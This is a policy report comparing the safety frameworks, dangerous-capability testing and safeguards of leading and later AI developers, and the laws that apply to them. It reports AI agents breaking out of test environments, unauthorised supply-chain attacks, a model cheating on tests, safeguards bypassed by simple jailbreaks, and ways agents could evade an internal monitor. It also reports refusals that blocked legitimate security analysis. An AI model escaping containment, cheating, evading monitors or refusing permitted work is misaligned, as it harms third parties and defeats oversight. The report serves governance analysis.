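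The difference matters because a company can fix an adoption problem quickly. If a company with median scores copied only the best governance provisions, which would require no new science, its governance score would rise by 55 points. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, so its overall score would rise by about 14 points, from 18 to 32 percent, almost level with Anthropic.

A score near zero everywhere can also reflect unwillingness rather than an innovation problem. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A company could make that promise immediately, so unwillingness is a likelier explanation than lack of knowledge.

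Companies outside the leading group had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, was the only one with a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and the chipmaker NVIDIA promised regular safety drills. The leaders could therefore learn from later or smaller developers. But a company can more easily promise a demanding procedure when its models are unlikely to trigger it.

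These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. SaferAI, the nonprofit where the researchers worked, also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning, so others can check the score. The gaps between companies are more informative than the low totals, which partly reflect a demanding standard that older industries took decades to reach.

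### Exposure gaps for four developers

The exposure-gap formula, E = d + S − C, gives a gap of about 23 months for DeepSeek (−12 + 39 − 4). Month 0 is September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. Anthropic had published its framework 12 months earlier, so d is −12. DeepSeek published its policy 39 months after Anthropic, so S is 39. DeepSeek's R1 model matched o1 after about four months, so C is 4.

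| Developer | Model, and the frontier model it matched | d | S | C | Exposure gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1, July 2024 (GPT-4o, May 2024) | −8 | At most 18 | 2 | At most 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 (o3, April 2025) | −19 | 17 for the draft, 23 for the final version | 3 | −5 or 1 |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 (o1, September 2024) | −12 | 39 | 4 | 23 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5, by January 2025 (GPT-4o, May 2024) | −8 | At least 33 | At most 8 | At least 17, still open in June 2026 |

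The calculations rest on several assumptions:

- A model "matches" another if it does about as well on general benchmarks. For Qwen 2.5 the evidence is a January 2025 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which reports that it beat GPT-4o on a range of benchmarks.
- Anthropic's 2023 policy is the leader's practice in every row, even though OpenAI built the models that the others matched.
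- Any published framework counts, however weak.
- Meta published by March 2025, when METR's list already had all twelve companies.
- DeepSeek adopted its policy when it published the summary. It may have used the policy internally before then.

The gaps measure how long each company had a near-frontier model without a public framework, not how long it had a dangerous model without safeguards. Anthropic itself did not activate its ASL-3 protections until May 2025, and nobody has shown that R1 or Qwen 2.5 needed equivalent ones.

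xAI's result is the least reassuring, although its gap is the shortest. The company published a draft in February 2025, five months before Grok 4. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 then exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final version, published in August, left out the specific thresholds. xAI had also weakened a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards, and had replaced "would" with "may" in several places. A framework can thus close the gap on paper and then change when a model reaches its limits. xAI may also have matched an older frontier model before Grok 4, which would make its gap longer.

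Meta and xAI signed the Seoul commitments, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Signing may have shortened the gap, but four companies are too few to show it. Two other signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework two years after the summit.

### Did the leaders start a race to the top?

Some people hope that a leading company can start a race to the top by publishing a demanding safety policy, which rivals then match or exceed to protect their reputations with recruits, customers and regulators. If this has happened, frameworks should have spread steadily after 2023, later ones should have been about as strong as the first, and the leaders should have kept raising their own standards.

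The timing suggests that government summits mattered more than the leaders' example. Few companies followed Anthropic in the first 15 months after it published its framework. At least seven then published theirs in the quarter of the French summit, and METR's list stayed at twelve for the rest of the year. Companies had publicly promised to publish frameworks, and the summit was an obvious occasion to do so. The leaders' example still mattered because it gave them a ready-made structure. Law is a less likely cause of this first wave, because California's requirement to publish a framework took effect only in 2026, though companies could see European rules coming. The Future of Life Institute links more recent updates to approaching legal deadlines.

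DeepSeek had made no promise in Seoul, and the example it followed came at least partly from China. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to risk categories from the second version of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework. 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) reports that two days before DeepSeek published its policy, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would slow down to strengthen security and alignment work. DeepSeek was probably not reacting to them, because it had already commissioned a risk assessment of one of its models from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November.

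Later frameworks have mostly not matched the early ones either. Eight of the twelve scored 20 percent or less, well below Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How the leaders have rewritten their promises

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. OpenAI, for example, left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets these changes as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it.

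The institute has campaigned for strict limits on advanced AI, so its reviewers may be quick to see a revision as a retreat. Some revisions added protection. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and the use of models inside the company, and Meta's explains its threat scenarios in more detail. Anthropic also explained publicly and at length why it dropped its unilateral pause in February 2026, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes elsewhere. But on the specific promise to stop, the evidence consistently points to a retreat.

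Anthropic can't have started the trend of weakening safety frameworks, although one reviewer blamed it for undermining them "across the board". xAI weakened its framework six months before Anthropic's decision, and Stelling and colleagues had already found several companies measuring risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's decision probably did make it easier for others to defend similar changes.

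Frequent revision also makes the leader's policy harder to copy. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them since February 2026. A company that copied the 2023 version would now have a stricter pause rule than Anthropic does.

Companies have still slowed development after weakening their safety promises. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). Neither company waited for an international agreement, although both had earlier endorsed a wider pause only if competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

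A later developer would gain little by copying Anthropic's remaining promise to wait. The promise applies only to a company with a significant lead, so it would never require a company that is still behind to stop.

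## Do later AI developers test and safeguard their models?

A safety framework is a promise about future releases, so what developers do when they release a model is better evidence of their standards. The table compares four Chinese releases from 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April.

| Release | Developer's own results on dangerous capabilities | Outside test | Main safeguards |
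|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Announced that it could build complete cyberattacks by itself | British government, the same month | Access for selected organisations only |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | No safety section in the technical report's contents list | US government, soon after release | Unclear |
| Kimi K3, July | None in the model card | British and US governments, before the weights came out | Did not stop attempts at cyberattacks |
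| GLM-5.3, August | Advertised as close to the best models on cyber tasks | US government, the following month | Two-week delay, refusal training, screening and monitoring |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Scores on one internal cyber test | None reported at launch | Less cyber material in training |

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists sections on the model's design, training and performance on tasks such as coding and Chinese writing, but none on safety. The report may discuss safety elsewhere in the text. DeepSeek was willing to publish unflattering results, such as its estimate that the model's reasoning was three to six months behind the frontier.

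Moonshot AI also tested its model's usefulness thoroughly. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, compares the model with five others on 45 benchmarks of reasoning, coding, office work and vision. None of these benchmarks mainly tests dangerous capabilities or safeguards.

The card's safety figures are about Moonshot's competitors. On a coding benchmark with 80 tasks, some of them on cybersecurity, Claude Fable 5 refused one task, and its safeguards passed another 13 to a fallback model. GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten tasks and GPT-5.5 three. Moonshot probably included these numbers because refusals lower a competitor's score. They also show that the leaders' safeguards were working during ordinary use, though they may have blocked some harmless tasks. Moonshot gives no matching figure for Kimi K3.

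Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company at first gave the model only to trusted partners. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

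Later developers in the United States aren't always more careful. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including no data on whether its models could do AI research. They also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Meta did somewhat better, partly because it pays outsiders who find flaws relevant to catastrophic risks.

### What government testers found

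Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published the results of a joint test of the model's cyber capabilities on 23 July, when Moonshot could still have changed its release plans.

On the 41 tests with browser flaws, a model earns more credit as it progresses from crashing the software to taking control of it. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks in June.

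In "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The simulated network has about 20 computers but no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so real networks should be harder to attack.

For these comparisons, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. The results therefore show that Kimi K3 was less capable than the American models, but they don't show which was more useful to a criminal, because ordinary customers get the American models with their safeguards on. Testing all the models with their public safeguards would answer that question better, and the gap would probably be smaller.

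Moonshot released the weights on schedule, four days after the joint report, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (闫, 2026). The 11 days between launch and release gave outsiders time for a limited test, but nothing obliged the company to wait for the results or act on them.

In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. On the only cyber benchmark, a set of difficult security puzzles, V4 Pro solved an estimated 32 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5. CAISI did not report whether V4 Pro would refuse harmful requests. An earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models found security shortcomings.

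Such tests can miss problems that appear only in particular conditions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may differ from other models in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Evaluations could miss such differences in any developer's models, but outsiders have more reason to worry when the developer publishes few safety results.

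### How well did GLM-5.3's safeguards work?

Most tests of GLM-5.3's capabilities have produced similar results. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

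GLM-5.3 also completed multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in other tests the model disobeyed its instructions and cheated to get correct answers. Cheating is not specific to later developers' models. UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

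The most detailed evidence about GLM-5.3's safeguards comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple ways of getting around the safeguards in simulated attacks worked between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the test. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on.

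Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result. It also chose the techniques and could have trained its own models to resist them. But even if the comparison with Claude were unfair, a 64 percent success rate would still indicate weak safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards can be broken too. In February, UK AISI described an automated method that defeats even the best-defended systems.

The exposure-gap formula gives a worse result for working safeguards than for published frameworks. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from the first day, so d was zero. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 similarly able to build complete attacks, but its safeguards were weak when Z.ai released it, so Z.ai's exposure gap opened in August 2026. Better safeguards on Z.ai's own service would not close the gap for people who had already downloaded the model.

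### Which safeguards work after a download?

With an open-weight model, a developer can build some protection into the weights, but the rest depends on whoever runs the copy.

| Safeguard | Does it come with the weights? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Yes | Users can alter the model |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Yes | Further training can restore some of the ability |
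| Screening requests and answers | Only if the host adds it | A malicious user won't |
| Monitoring how people use the model | No | The developer sees only its own service |
| Banning a user's account | No | A private copy needs no account |
| Correcting a safeguard later | Only in new copies | Old copies still work |
| Withdrawing the model | No | Nobody can recall every copy |

Z.ai protects GLM-5.3 with screening, monitoring, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. A downloaded copy comes with only the training, so it lacks the two protections that a company can improve after it discovers misuse.

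AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training material and from the practice tasks used to improve the model, but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

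If the score is the share of tasks solved, filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent. That is a meaningful drop in ability, but the model kept most of its ability and still did better than its predecessor. One likely reason is that filtering the new training material would not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training. Many of the skills for attacking software are also ordinary programming skills, so a developer can't remove them all without making the model worse at coding.

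Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In October 2026, UK AISI studied filtering in open-weight AI models of proteins and found that it could reduce dangerous abilities without much harm to useful ones. But the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

Moonshot also said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A company usually behind the frontier can meet that aim easily. Like DeepSeek's risk tiers, the aim also restricts the company less as other companies' models improve.

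Filtering and refusal training can still make misuse harder for people without the skill or equipment to alter a model, but they are much less likely to stop a well-funded group. UK AISI concluded that defenders have only a short time to prepare before today's best cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic).

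### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, compares nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. On the overall scale, an A is 4 and an F is 0. The figures below are the institute's.

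| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D− |

In risk assessment, the area closest to dangerous-capability testing, the top three companies are far ahead of the rest. But the later developers are not behind in every area. For harms that AI already causes, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C−, better than Meta's D− and xAI's F.

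Critics often say that the index rewards disclosure more than safety. Ten of its 37 indicators are about sharing information. A company that tests its models carefully but keeps the results private would get a low grade, while another could earn credit for publishing alarming results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model works in practice.

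The main result does not change if we leave out the information-sharing grades and average the other five areas equally. The top four companies stay in the same order, and Meta is still ahead of the remaining five. This answers only part of the criticism, because secrecy can lower the other grades too. The experts could not give credit for tests they had never heard of, so an F for risk assessment may mean that a company did little testing or that it published little.

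The index is also out of date for the later developers. Its evidence ends on 3 June, before Z.ai's delay, Moonshot's data filtering and DeepSeek's risk policy. Moonshot is not among the nine companies it covers.

### Failures at the leading companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

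OpenAI had a safety framework, and the index had just ranked it first for risk assessment. Refusal training and customer account bans would have helped little, because the failure happened inside the company. The index's reviewers, working from evidence that predated the break-in, had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before broad use "rather than after". Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and the company extended that monitoring.

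Independent testers have had accidents too. UK AISI found that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It then examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target relies on. AISI has since changed the security of its tests. It also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models, so a leading developer's newer model can be worse in this respect.

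The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the American company Frontier Security, Kimi K3 also broke out of a British government cyber-testing environment. The newspaper mentions similar breaches involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

These incidents complicate the advice that later developers should test more, because a test of dangerous capabilities can itself cause harm if the isolation fails. Even OpenAI and a government institute have failed to isolate their tests. A newcomer that copies the leaders' tests also needs secure computers to run them on and people to monitor the agents.

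### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders can study these models more freely. For example, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular describes running its own copy of Kimi K3 on three sets of security tests, from small technical problems to open-ended research on real targets. With a closed model, researchers usually need the developer's permission to work without its safeguards. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Hall, says that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

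Outside testing improves safety mainly when it happens early enough to influence the release. Most published tests of GLM-5.3 appeared after anyone could download it. The results can help defenders prepare and help Z.ai with its next model, but they can't change the copies already in use. Testers need access before the weights are released, and developers can give it to them.

Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial American models. Hall reports that their safety restrictions made them refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot similarly argues that open models help defend older software that gets little attention from security experts. Fasano and colleagues agree that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly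 help attackers.

Another defence is that a model behind the frontier adds less danger than the frontier model did. This was reasonable for Kimi K3 in July, when the best American models were clearly better at cyberattacks. It is less convincing for GLM-5.3, because the leading developers had restricted access to their strongest capabilities or safeguarded them, so criminals may get more help from a weaker model that anyone can use freely than from a stronger one that refuses them.

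Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted by Hall, doubts that restricting American companies would keep such capabilities from malicious people, since comparable models are available elsewhere. He is probably right about the long run, but a delay can still be useful. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived.

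Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Many users could not afford the leaders' models even if they wanted the safeguards those models have. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would hurt firms that can't pay the largest American companies' fees. It cites an estimate that about 80 percent of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't justify skipping safety tests, since a tested model can be just as cheap.

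The people who run a model can also apply some safeguards themselves. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom Hall also quotes, points out that safety increasingly depends on the system around a model, including which files an agent may open and whether it works in an isolated environment. A hospital or bank can set those limits for an open-weight model as well as for a closed one. This protects honest users from accidents, but it doesn't stop people who download a model to misuse it.

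Later developers usually have less money for testing, and tests for biological or cyber risks need specialists and secure facilities. But limited resources don't fully explain why they publish so little. Moonshot reported results on 45 benchmarks for Kimi K3, some from its own tests and others from outside sources, so it could probably have afforded a few tests of dangerous capabilities.

Moonshot may well have tested Kimi K3 privately. It had an internal cyber test by October, and its statement that Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Kimi K3 implies that it ran the test on both models. It may have tested Kimi K3 only after release, but other developers could also have results that nobody outside has seen. Private testing can make a model safer if the developer acts on the results, but it doesn't help customers choose a model or let outsiders check whether the tests were any good. A developer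 could fix much of this by publishing a short summary of its tests with each release, and Moonshot made a start with its pair of scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

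## What is making later AI developers adopt safety practices?

The first wave of safety frameworks came mostly from companies that had made a public promise in Seoul and faced a summit deadline. Binding laws, outside assessors, lawsuits and diplomacy have since added pressure. The table sorts these pressures by how clearly they have changed what developers do.

| Pressure | Later developers it can reach | Evidence of changed behaviour by December 2026 |
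|---|---|---|
| Public promises with a summit deadline | Companies that signed in Seoul | Good: at least seven published frameworks in one quarter |
| China's registration rules | Companies with public services in China | Good for banned content, little for weapons or cyberattacks |
| Outside tests | Any developer whose model outsiders can use | Some, most clearly at OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large US companies | Some updated frameworks |
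| EU AI Act and its code | Companies offering large models in the EU | Weak, and mostly about publishing documents |
| Singapore Consensus | Companies whose staff took part | None visible |
| New York and Illinois laws | Much the same companies as California's | Too new |
| Assessors working inside companies | None known | Too new |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Only indirectly | Too new |
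| US–China talks | Only through their governments | Too new |

### Three US state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

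Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their tests for catastrophic risk and disclose how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents, but they only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses.

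The New York State Senate (2026) used the same thresholds and much of the same wording in the amended RAISE Act. Illinois did too, but added a yearly audit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
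| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside checks | Developer discloses any it used | Developer discloses any it used | Independent audit every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The California and New York laws set no minimum level of safety. They mainly let the state fine a large company for breaking its own safety framework. A company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in its framework in 2025, and California's law would still allow that kind of change if the company explained it.

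The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that regulators should start by requiring transparency. This argument is reasonable where nobody yet knows what a good safeguard looks like, but less convincing for established practices such as internal audit, which most frameworks omitted in 2025.

The fines are also small. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that the law counts as large. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Companies probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fines, and they may also worry more about the law's protection for safety staff who report violations.

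Officials in California and New York depend largely on what companies and their staff tell them. Both states keep incident reports confidential and define an incident narrowly, as death, injury, harm from a catastrophe or some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have qualified, because it injured nobody and began during a test.

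Illinois's audits should give outsiders more information. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, so a company with an undemanding framework could do well in the audit.

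Audit requirements have been hard to get through legislatures. A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators later removed the requirement. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York also dropped an audit requirement after fierce opposition. New York's proposed second RAISE Act would bring back audits, by state-licensed auditors, and might limit companies' computing power (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*).

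There is only modest evidence that SB 53 has changed behaviour. The five leading developers that had frameworks in June 2026 had all published them before the law took effect. But the Future of Life Institute links some later updates to legal deadlines, so the law may be better at keeping frameworks in place than at producing new ones.

### Which later developers fall outside the state laws?

A developer has to exceed both thresholds before a state can fine it for lacking a framework. Few companies publish their computing totals, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimates, as CSIS reported them for May 2026. Only three models exceed 10²⁶ operations in these estimates: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list is almost certainly incomplete, since it includes no Claude or Gemini model.

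| Later developer | More than $500 million in revenue? | Known model above 10²⁶? | Likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Probably, with affiliates | Yes | Full duties |
| Meta, Amazon, Alibaba | Yes | No | Full duties if a model passes the threshold |
| Z.ai | No, $105 million in 2025 | No | Lighter duties at most in 2026 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Mistral | Unclear | No | Unclear |

The computing threshold tends to miss later developers because they can match an older model with less computation, as DeepSeek-V3 did with GPT-4. Suppose a leader trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a later developer matches it with a sixth of that, or 5 × 10²⁵. The threshold would cover only the leader, though the two models are equally capable.

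Distillation makes this worse, because the operations used to train the stronger model don't count towards the copy's total. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models with computing costs of at least $5 million, but New York removed the provision. CSIS points out that a rule about distillation would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

The revenue test adds a delay. A start-up that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028. With a capability lag of four to eight months, it could have a dangerous capability for much of 2027 with no legal duty to publish a framework.

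A smaller developer above the computing threshold must still report serious incidents, but the California and New York laws set fines only for large developers.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. They preferred to spare small companies the cost for now. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that.

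### Open weights released abroad

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under all three states' laws, because they define deployment to include letting others copy or modify a model. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If a New York bank runs a large Chinese model on its own computers, the model is arguably operating in New York, even if its developer has never done business there.

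Collecting a fine would be much harder. Alibaba would not want to endanger its US business, but a start-up with no American office or assets could ignore the fine. Large developers that fail to register in New York can also be fined $1,000 a day, but even a full year of fines would total only $365,000, a small sum for a company of that size.

New York opened the registration website for its AI safety law on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state has not named the companies it expects to register, but it must publish a list of those that do. That list will be an early sign of whether any Chinese developer accepts that the law applies to it.

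Nobody is clearly responsible for altered copies of a model. Someone who downloads a model and trains away its refusals uses far too little computation to count as a frontier developer. The original developer can argue that another person caused the harm, and New York's law expressly preserves that argument.

Lawmakers would currently find it hard to require protections that still work after a model is downloaded. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that researchers could reverse "unlearning", a way of removing dangerous knowledge from a model, by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples. Lawmakers could more realistically require testing before developers release the weights, but none of the three states makes release depend on the results.

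### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act covers more of the later developers. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test, so it would cover the later developer in the example above. CSIS counted about 18 models above the EU threshold as of May 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can also apply the strictest duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

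Developers above the threshold must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against cyberattacks. Giving the weights away does not exempt them. The duties took effect in stages:

- **August 2025:** the duties began for new models.
- **August 2026:** the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.
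- **August 2027:** models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.

The Act describes the duties only broadly. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. The code requires outside evaluation, but a company can skip this if its model is similar to one already judged safe or if it can't find suitable experts. Companies complained that even this limited requirement went further than the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, replied that companies should not be the ones to evaluate their own work.

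Mistral signed the EU's full code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No major Chinese developer was among the early signatories. Developers that did not sign must still obey the AI Act if they offer a covered model in the EU, but regulators have to assess their compliance without the code's common format.

xAI published its final framework in August 2025, the month the duties began. The timing suggests that European law had some influence, although xAI had also promised a framework in Seoul. Mistral had no public framework ten months later. That doesn't prove a breach, because the code lets companies give regulators more than they publish. The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it will make much difference.

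### China's binding rules

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can keep an unregistered service off the market, so developers have a strong reason to comply. Hundreds of services have registered.

The assessments focus on forbidden political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial rights. They put much less weight on whether a model could plan a cyberattack or help make a weapon. Companies seem to have concentrated on the harms the regulator checks for, which may help explain why Z.ai and Alibaba did better in the AI Safety Index on existing harms than on risk assessment.

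The registration rules do not apply to a model offered only to users abroad, so a Chinese developer can publish weights for foreign users without the assessment it needs for a chatbot in China.

Two proposals could change this. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to the news site ifeng. In October, the commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but simplify licensing for open-source exports, AsiaOne reported. If the ministry used the licences to examine dangerous capabilities, China would have a check on weights before their release. But the ministry could equally use them just to protect Chinese technology.

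DeepSeek published its risk policy a month after the planning agency's announcement, possibly to prepare for the new law. Its earlier work with Concordia AI suggests it had other reasons too.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. *An update on independent evaluators*, which announced the arrangement, compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations.

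| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's control | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and less freedom to publish. METR is only partly comparable to bank examiners, because they work for a government and a bank can't send them away. METR has no such legal backing. It also works at both companies, which suggests that there are few qualified assessors.

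These arrangements are too recent to have a track record, but an earlier visit to OpenAI changed the company's practices. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error), but it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

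No later developer is publicly known to have accepted assessors on the same terms. xAI and Microsoft have come closest by agreeing to let CAISI examine models before release. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind made a similar agreement, and that Anthropic and OpenAI each already had one. DeepSeek's use of Concordia AI is also a step toward those terms, but it covered one model rather than the company.

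Testing an open-weight model doesn't show how its developer guards unreleased models, supervises its own agents or decides what to release. These are the things outsiders know least about at Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Developers of open-weight models may therefore still need embedded assessors, even though anyone can test their models.

### Lawsuits and customers

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI is a leading developer, but a win for the state could also make it harder for later developers that skip common precautions to claim that they took reasonable care.

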